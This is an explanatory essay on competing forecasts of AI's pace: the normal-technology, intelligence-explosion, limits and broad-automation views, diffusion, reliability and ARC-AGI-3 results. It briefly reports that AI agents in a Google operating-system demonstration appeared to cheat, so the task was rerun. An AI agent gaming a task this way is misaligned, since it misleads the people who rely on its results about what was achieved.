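# Gradual, rapid or transformative: the main positions on the future of AI and what each predicts

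## What the positions disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Most of its recent advances come from large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell them as assistants and as "agents" that carry out tasks on their own. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about where this leads. Some expect AI to change working life over several decades, much as electricity did. Others expect machines to overtake people at almost every kind of thinking within a few years, and the world to change radically soon afterwards.

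In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. The communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds the same generation of systems impressive at companies' messier everyday work, but far weaker than benchmarks and well-known forecasts imply.

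### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but definitions vary. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) requires only that a system match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, which some present models arguably do already. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* sets a higher standard, requiring AGI to outperform humans on most tasks. Two people can therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

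"Strong AGI" is a stricter term. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that members of two opposed camps wrote together, defines it roughly as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, although some writers use the two terms interchangeably.

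Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. It could in principle last weeks or decades, so people speak of fast and slow takeoffs. The usual mechanism behind a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then build better ones still. The Indian Express reserves this term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involved, while other writers also apply it when AI does most of the work. The difference matters because AI could speed up research a good deal while people still choose what to work on.

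A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across the whole economy and keeps improving as it spreads. Electricity is the standard example. Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use its diffusion.

### Three questions, not one scale

People use "gradual", "rapid" and "transformative" to answer different questions: how fast the abilities of AI systems grow, how long the world takes to change once those abilities exist, and how far the change goes in the end. An answer to one question leaves the others largely open, so the words don't form a single scale from small, slow change to huge, sudden change.

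*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes how automated AI research might lead to superintelligence within a few years. In the Asterisk essay, they say that they expect progress to be continuous, without a sudden leap, and very fast once AI systems automate AI research. A quantity that doubles every four months grows continuously, yet it increases eightfold in a year and about five-hundredfold in three. To refute their forecast, a critic would therefore have to show that the growth rate will stay low or that growth will stop, not just that AI improves without leaps.

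The word "transformative" causes a similar confusion on the other side. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known defenders of a slow transition, set out their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, also April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". By normal they mean that a technology remains a tool under human control and that its effects arrive through slow adoption by people and organisations. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the building of applications and adoption each run on their own timescale, and that the large economic and social effects will take decades.

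Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as industrial machinery took over most physical ones. Their title, "AI as Normal Technology", does not mean that AI's effects will be small.

"AI as Normal Technology" expects the changes from AI to go very far eventually, with people still in charge, but it declines to predict what lies beyond a world with AI much more advanced than today's. It compares this to the position of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like but could not have foreseen electricity or computers. It also regards superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as an incoherent idea.

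Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish the growth of AI's abilities from change in the world. They accept that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by 2027 or 2028, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years. They believe both can be true because a benchmark captures only part of a job.

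The questions are distinct but related, and much of the dispute is about how they connect. Strong AGI would by definition learn unfamiliar tasks and cope with new settings as well as top humans do. It could then do much of the slow work of adoption itself, such as redesigning how an office runs or handling the odd cases that ordinary software can't. Someone who expects strong AGI soon therefore has a reason to expect fast change in the world too, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their framework would have failed if strong AGI were in use within a decade. But they doubt that a laboratory can build it by making models larger. They think it requires a feedback loop with the real world, so slow deployment would hold back the growth of abilities as well as their effects. Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly see the opposite dependence, in which enough ability, above all at AI research, overcomes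 the remaining obstacles.

### Direction against speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the most dramatic outlook, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three claims. The first, imminent self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and that this loop will dramatically speed up progress. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that the loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every mental task. The third, imminent transformation, is that superintelligence will remake the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps by squeezing a century of technological progress into a decade or by raising economic growth to unprecedented rates.

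Self-improvement and superintelligence both concern the growth of AI's abilities, while transformation combines how fast the world changes with how much it changes. Each claim also builds on the one before it. As an illustration, someone who gives each claim even odds if the one before it is true should give the whole outlook a one in eight chance. The probability that AI transforms the world could be higher, since a very large change could also happen without a self-improvement loop, for example if AI systems well short of superintelligence took over ordinary work in every industry.

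Williams points out that each claim, whether about self-improvement, superintelligence or transformation, involves a direction, a speed and a scale. Someone can accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research but deny that this will happen soon or set off an intelligence explosion. Williams sympathises with such sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than proponents expect. He knows of no argument that refutes the outlook outright. He concludes that sceptics must allow that they may be wrong, and that societies should give this possibility a lot of weight in their decisions.

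The agreement he finds on direction depends partly on whom he counts. His "responsible" sceptics exclude anyone who believes that human abilities have some mysterious basis no machine could replicate, or who confidently predicts that the current approach is about to fail. These are the people who dispute the direction most, so leaving them out reduces the disagreement he finds. Even so, one of the sceptics he names, Narayanan, argues that the usual concept of superintelligence makes no sense, which is an objection to the idea itself rather than to its predicted date. The claim of a shared direction fits self-improvement and transformation reasonably well but is shakier for superintelligence.

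### How much of the dispute is technical

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about history and technological change, and they doubt that more knowledge of AI systems would settle them. They sort the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI soon and a profound change with it, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-range predictions and reach different conclusions. Strong skeptics think that such predictions are impossible or not worth making.

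One example is a long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off, but he maintains that each S-curve gives way to a steeper one, so that technology as a whole grows exponentially without end. Modis replies that the apparent exponential is just the middle stretch of one larger S-curve. The data fit both views, because the two curves look alike until the S-curve bends. Neither kind of extrapolation has a good record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated exponentially from the growth of coal output and concluded that technological progress would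 be nearly vertical by 2025.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone with a view on the future of AI has to take a stand, openly or not, on whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, on how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and on the long-run path of innovation. For the path of innovation they offer a simple model. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary part of a process, which limits what one gains by speeding up the other parts. Let B stand for the growth of bottlenecks across the economy and I for the growth of innovations that break through them:

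- If B > I, each advance costs more effort than the last, and progress stagnates.
- If B = I, new ideas keep pace with new obstacles, and progress stays roughly steady.
- If B < I, each advance makes the next one easier, and progress runs away. This is the "singularity" of the older literature.

Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep the pace of discovery steady. Taken alone, this points towards stagnation. It does not rule out the runaway case, because AI might supply research effort much faster than universities and companies can train researchers.

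Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, since their view requires non-biological intelligence to be feasible, historical patterns to persist and exponential growth to continue. This is persuasive against those who call the outcome inevitable, but less so against people who only give odds, such as Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who think strong AGI within a decade is more likely than not. Some of the dispute has become easier to measure since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. For instance, METR, an outside research organisation, estimated how much AI is speeding up AI research inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

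### Four positions on pace

Most of the argument about pace is between four positions. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the normal-technology view, that adoption sets the pace and the change will take decades. Kokotajlo and his co-authors hold the intelligence-explosion view, that AI will automate AI research and the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence.

The limits view holds that present methods will stall before reaching general intelligence and that further progress will need new discoveries. Its best-known advocate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that he sees no evidence that one of Anthropic's strongest models was an important step towards broad superintelligence. He attributes much of the recent improvement to conventional software tools that developers have combined with language models, and he stresses that nobody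 knows whether the upward trends will continue. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a blunter but narrower claim in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence.

On the broad-automation view, which the economic forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu defend, research automation matters less, and AI transforms the economy mainly by doing ordinary work everywhere.

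| Position | How fast abilities grow | How long the world takes to change | How far the change goes | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-technology | Steadily; the need for real-world feedback limits the pace | Decades | As far as electricity or the internet, perhaps further in the long run; people keep control | Narayanan, Kapoor |
| Limits | Present methods stall; new discoveries must come first | No common answer | Short of general intelligence with present methods; open after that | Marcus, Newport |
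| Intelligence-explosion | Continuously, then very fast once AI automates AI research | A short time after superintelligence arrives | Further than any earlier technology | Kokotajlo and his co-authors |
| Broad-automation | Without an explosion driven by research alone | As AI takes over ordinary work, industry by industry | A transformed economy | Erdil, Besiroglu |

Many experts combine parts of these positions. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, yet he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us* that he expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, which is faster than the normal-technology view allows. Naam thinks that popular forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, but he disputes the growth rate and does not claim that present methods have reached their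 limits. Experts who agree about pace can also disagree about who would end up in control, which is the subject of the separate doctrines of dominance, extinction and replacement.

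## AI as a normal technology that spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a slow transition in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, focusing mostly on what happens after a model exists. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated the argument in September and answered some of their critics. At the time, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

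Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they had probably misunderstood it. By their logic, neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in their view.

### Four stages between a method and its effects

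Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their four-stage framework from research on how innovations spread. The first stage, invention, is the development of new methods, such as large language models, that extend what AI can do. Product development turns those methods into products people can use. In early adoption, individuals learn to work with these products. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, laws and norms change to make full use of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the factors that limit its speed.

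| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding, as researchers crowd into the same approaches |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | The work of finishing a product; the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
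| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Separating the stages matters because speeding up one does not speed up the others. Suppose, for illustration, that developing a new method takes one year, turning it into a good product takes two, learning to use it takes five and reorganising around it takes twelve. The whole process would take twenty years. If AI reduced the first two stages to nothing, it would still take seventeen.

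Critics have challenged this premise most at the product stage. AI researchers often cite the "bitter lesson", a term from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI methods but deny that it has ever been true of products. For example, the systems that recommend posts on social media run on general machine learning but still need roughly a million lines of ordinary code. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique, replies that AI now writes much of that ordinary code, citing Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which wrote about 90% of its own code.

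A demonstration from May 2026 supports both sides to some extent. Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had rerun the task after the agents appeared to cheat, and that it released neither the prompt nor the code. People had done a lot of work before the agents started. But the five also saw the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. For software at least, product development probably slows the spread of AI less than it did when the essay came out.

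### Capability and reliability

A system that works on average can still be too unreliable to deploy. Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how consistently it does it. Two programs might each process 90 out of 100 invoices correctly, which would give them the same score on a benchmark. The first always fails on handwritten invoices, so the firm can send those to a clerk and save much of the work. The second fails on a different ten each time, so someone has to check all 100 and the firm saves little.

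Long tasks make the problem worse because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

How much unreliability matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on this in a 2025 debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan said tools that research a question and write a report were already more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a reader can discard a bad report while a shopping agent takes costly actions. Cotra asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be very convincing, since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for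 long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could make agents reliable without new ideas. In February 2026, he and Kapoor published *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, which sets out to quantify the gap.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes can injure people. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because developers had to encounter rare situations on real roads while the public tolerated few accidents. In medicine, adoption figures can overstate how much doctors rely on AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using it, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible because even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch an error. They think malpractice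 liability, professional codes and medical device regulation will keep most doctors from letting AI make the decision.

These restraints work only on people who respect them, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They wrote the essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who discussed their comparison of AI with electricity, the car and the internet in *Is artificial intelligence normal?* (2026). By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will affect the labour market slowly but rejects their view of its dangers. Slow diffusion is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or biological weapons, so for those risks Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate claim, that defenders can keep up if societies invest enough in defence.

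### Factories and electric motors

The best-known precedent for slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. Many owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, and gained fairly little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required workers and managers who knew how to run the new layouts, and often new buildings. On this analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures would also gain fairly little.

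The IMF (2025) describes the same pattern for other general-purpose technologies. Steam power required moving workers into factories, and computing required firms to reshape their administration. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 and were smaller than historians had believed, partly because the sectors using steam were at first a small part of the economy. This causes a further delay, because even if every adopter benefits fully, national figures hardly change until adopters make up a large share of the economy.

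But AI might be able to help with its own adoption, unlike the electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory. *The Platform*, an essay on what it calls implementation capacity, argues that AI can eventually speed up every stage from design to deployment and later adaptation. For instance, an AI system could connect a new program to a company's old databases, draft new procedures and answer staff questions about them.

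Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better abilities won't remove the barriers to diffusion, because many of these barriers are coordination problems and institutions that resist reform. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century even though the disadvantages of not modernising it have become obvious. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise suggests that many obstacles to deployment may be harder for better models to remove than people often assume. The reply is convincing for laws, liability and anything that requires many parties to agree, but much less so for training and technical integration, which consist largely of work that AI is getting better at. How much time AI could save therefore depends on which obstacles cause most of the delay, and this surely differs between a hospital and a software company.

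Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't holding it back. Earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains, so what remains slow tends to be slow for other reasons, such as regulation. In science, they argue that AI will help researchers produce more papers when the scarce resource is readers' attention, and the extra papers could make it harder for a new idea to get noticed. They see a similar problem in legal services, because if both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many documents, each also has twice as many to answer.

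A firm that reorganises around AI in two years could nevertheless undercut a rival that takes ten. Cotra took this further in her debate with Narayanan, suggesting that companies might have to let AI make all their important decisions because every competitor was doing so, leaving human chief executives in charge only on paper. Narayanan agreed that the world is heading that way, and compared it to how companies today can't compete without the internet. But he expected the change to take decades, with people's jobs shifting towards whatever AI can't yet do.

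His answer doesn't really explain why competition would take that long. Competition is fierce in software and much weaker in public agencies, courts and hospitals, so some industries would probably change far sooner than others. Cotra said that AI will take a long time to reach the last job because the most conservative and regulated sectors will delay it. But she was worried about the first place where AI has explosive consequences, and slow adoption in hospitals wouldn't delay those.

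*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection to the electricity analogy. It accepts that institutions are slow, but argues that this is a fact about institutions, not AI. Earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI could do the thinking itself, so even a slow transition might lead to an outcome quite unlike electrification. Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, had a similar complaint about the name. One of them associated "normal technology" with smartphones and autocorrect, but thought Narayanan seemed to be describing a gradual path to systems that could run a company on their own.

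Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. This clarifies the name but doesn't answer the objection about where the change ends. The history of electricity is decent evidence about how fast organisations change, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can do most mental work.

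### Access, use and depth of use

Electricity needed power stations and wiring, whereas a company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. This is the most common reason for thinking that AI will spread much faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that "deployment is not diffusion," because diffusion depends on how many people use a system, for how long and for what. They concede that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

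"AI as Normal Technology" relies most on a study of the use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024. The study found that 40% of American adults used such tools, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. As a rough illustration, if 40% of workers were users, the average user would have spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a forty-hour week with AI.

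The same study concluded that generative AI was spreading faster than the personal computer, which had reached 20% of adults within three years of its first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because computers were expensive and the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. They think AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by intensity of use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that smartphones, search engines and social media would be fairer comparisons, and that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own systems. Both criticisms seem partly right, so the study is a poor basis for claiming that AI is spreading either faster or slower than earlier technologies.

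ChatGPT's growth has caused a similar argument. A widely shared chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than earlier apps. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months of people trying it out of curiosity doesn't show whether they have changed how they work, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. But the second figure is also early, and doesn't show how use developed afterwards.

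Their most interesting example is the use of "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. People had been slow to learn about a useful feature, as the normal-technology view predicts, but a change to the product quickly overcame much of that delay. Better design may therefore remove some barriers to adoption without decades of learning.

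All these figures are from 2023 to 2025, before the agents that now work on some tasks for long periods. They are strong evidence that access and deep use are different, but weak evidence of how fast deep use is growing today. A better measure would come from asking the same companies the same question every year, and separating those that use AI at all from those where it has changed how the work gets done.

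Even good adoption figures could fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect wide but light use in the early years of a general-purpose technology, with deep use following as organisations adapt. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can explain the same pattern differently: today's systems can't yet do whole jobs, and deep use will follow quickly once they can. Their forecast also doesn't require ordinary companies to adopt much AI beforehand, because the feedback loop they describe runs inside AI companies. Adoption figures start to distinguish the two views only when we also know what the systems can reliably do. Once an AI can do a whole job reliably and cheaply, a delay of many years before firms use it would support the normal-technology view, while adoption within months would count against it.

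### An AI that fits into existing jobs

Perhaps a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't require much reorganisation. Companies already know how to take on a new employee, who reads the manual, asks questions and picks up the rest. An AI that could do this would fit into the existing email system and chain of command. Factory owners had to rebuild because electric motors were so different from steam engines, but such an AI would be meant to resemble the worker it replaces.

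In a newsletter essay from May 2025, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are extremely sceptical that agents will be "drop-in replacements" that let a business skip careful testing and integration. One reason is that, unlike a human employee, a model of that time didn't retain what it learned while working. If it worked out how to use an unfamiliar software library with a user's help, the next user had to give the same help again, because the experience hadn't changed the model itself. An employer can also rely on contracts, licences and references when hiring a person, but has little of the kind for an AI.

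Strong AGI would by definition learn on the job, so an inability to learn can't be an objection to it. The real disagreement is then about whether such systems will exist soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations must rebuild themselves is most plausible for AI that is far less flexible than a human colleague.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think AI's effects depend on power rather than intelligence. Many people who expect superintelligence assume instead that smarter systems will gain ever more power. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors could, mostly because of tools and knowledge rather than changes in their brains. AI is one of those tools, and when it improves, the people who use it become more capable too. Narayanan and Kapoor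 therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, so in their view better models alone won't lead to a superintelligence that outmatches everyone.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true only because the comparison counts every improvement in AI as an improvement on the human side too, so AI can never get ahead. It cites chess as a warning. Former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person had nothing left to add. It also argues that intelligence and power are closely linked in practice, since powerful people who aren't brilliant themselves hire people who are.

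In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe chess as an unusual task in which speed of calculation gives machines a decisive advantage. In most other areas, they believe, trained people using simple tools already come close to the best possible performance, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critique, these predictions are already wrong or soon will be, and speed doesn't explain AI's success at predicting protein structures, where human methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%.

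In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarify that the limit isn't fixed, since better data and training can improve human forecasts too. But this makes their claim harder to test, because a strong AI forecaster could also count as a tool that improves human forecasters.

I would keep the distinction between intelligence and power but draw weaker conclusions from it. A brilliant adviser without money, staff or legal authority can't change much. However, people give these things to advisers who prove useful, and they could give them to AI too. The distinction is a reason to expect delay and to pay attention to what people choose to give AI, but it doesn't show that AI can't become far better than people at most mental tasks.

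### Why self-improvement would not escape the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors, to lead to superintelligence. Such systems could seemingly progress inside a laboratory without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers. But they argue in the guide that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are external, and that improving a system's technical design can't overcome them. Their original essay barely mentioned self-improvement, which surprised the writer Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

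The part about deployment follows from everything above, but the part about building needs a further argument, which Narayanan sketches in his World Bank slides. AI companies made a lot of progress by training models on the internet, but he thinks that phase is over and AI now has to learn by doing. For many tasks, he told Cotra, AI has to learn inside real organisations doing real work, because that is where unusual cases turn up. Organisations adopt AI slowly when its mistakes have serious consequences. An automated researcher might invent a better learning algorithm, but it couldn't work out from first principles how a particular hospital deals with a patient whose records have gone missing.

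*Lab vs. Life*, which examines the essay premise by premise, says that if the essay is right, each round of AI progress would have to wait until people had widely deployed the results of the last one. It also reports the objection that an AI might develop general skills while becoming extremely good at programming, and then need little feedback to do well in other areas. Cotra raised the same possibility with Narayanan, suggesting that training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his thesis.

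The case for slow progress depends a good deal on how much real-world experience an AI system needs. People need little, and a competent new employee can learn an unfamiliar job in months. If AI learned as efficiently, and if one copy could pass on what it had learned to all the others, a few early customers might supply enough real-world feedback before the system was widely deployed.

The argument seems weakest for AI research. Much of that work is writing code and running experiments on computers, so an AI company can generate the feedback without outside customers. Cotra's main worry was that companies would use AI almost entirely for their own research, so that the rest of the world would notice little until very capable systems suddenly arrived. Narayanan predicted that the outside world would change gradually whatever happened inside the companies, but he said his views would change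 substantially if AI systems there were quickly gaining broad authority, for example to lead teams and move significant amounts of money.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and has more unsolved research problems than they had realised. They wrote this in September 2025, about a year before METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In a note to the same passage, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

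Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises would hold even if AI could improve itself. Such an AI would not rewrite liability law or modernise air traffic control on its own, and many institutions would probably still be slow to change. The claim most at risk is that powerful AI can't be built without slow, widespread deployment first. If that claim is wrong, very capable systems could arrive while most organisations are still getting used to much weaker ones, and the decades of gradual adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor expect might not happen.

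## The claim that present methods will run out

The limits view predicts that AI's abilities will stall under present methods, whereas the normal-technology view can accept that they will keep growing. Supporters of the limits view have three different reasons, which people often treat as one. The architecture argument is that language models are the wrong kind of machine. The resource argument is that each improvement takes several times more computing power and money than the last, which can't continue. The measurement argument is that AI has improved less than it seems, because benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to specify and grade.

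One of these arguments can be right while the others are wrong. Language models might be the right kind of machine and still become too expensive to improve. Benchmarks might exaggerate progress, but that wouldn't mean progress is about to stop.

### The wrong kind of machine

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of the architecture argument. A language model learns to predict the next word, so in his view it picks up the structure of language without grounding in the world. It also lacks lasting memory, because it doesn't learn from new experiences and works within a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as acknowledging that such models are becoming really good at writing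 code but saying that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all."

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models". These systems learn from cameras, robots and other sensors, predict the result of each possible action, and choose accordingly. It isn't quite clear how firmly he rules out language models. In June 2026 he said that improving them could be one path but "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026). A month later, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he considers them a dead end, and only this second position belongs to the limits view.

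The AI researcher François Chollet has a related worry. He thinks most benchmarks measure knowledge more than reasoning, which favours systems trained on vast amounts of text, and he has developed a series of tests in response. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a model has to infer a pattern from examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

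Models improved quickly on both tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, scores rose from below 1% to above 60% in less than six months, according to figures in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, with the model's reasoning retained |
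|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness) |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories (compaction). The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from the model.

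GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly in July partly because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on retained reasoning and compaction. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold rather than threefold, so these two figures may not come from the same set of games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair, provided nobody developed them for the test and every customer can use them.

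This weakens LeCun's argument about memory. Some apparent failures of reasoning were failures of memory, and fairly simple software fixed them without a new architecture. Marcus could cite this in support of his own view, since he attributes much of the recent improvement to conventional software around the models. But this software contains no knowledge of the games, and the model still has to work them out. However, remembering the earlier moves of a game is much easier than continual learning, in which a system would keep what it learned on one job and use it on the next. The ARC scores provide very little evidence about continual learning.

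ARC Prize scores depend on how efficiently a model plays, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. ARC Prize takes the number of actions used by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the model used, and squares the result. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human gets 1%. One that finished every level with about 26% more actions would get roughly 63%.

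It is also uncertain how far the skill extends beyond these games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Astra, which came out later, could also have been trained on them. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

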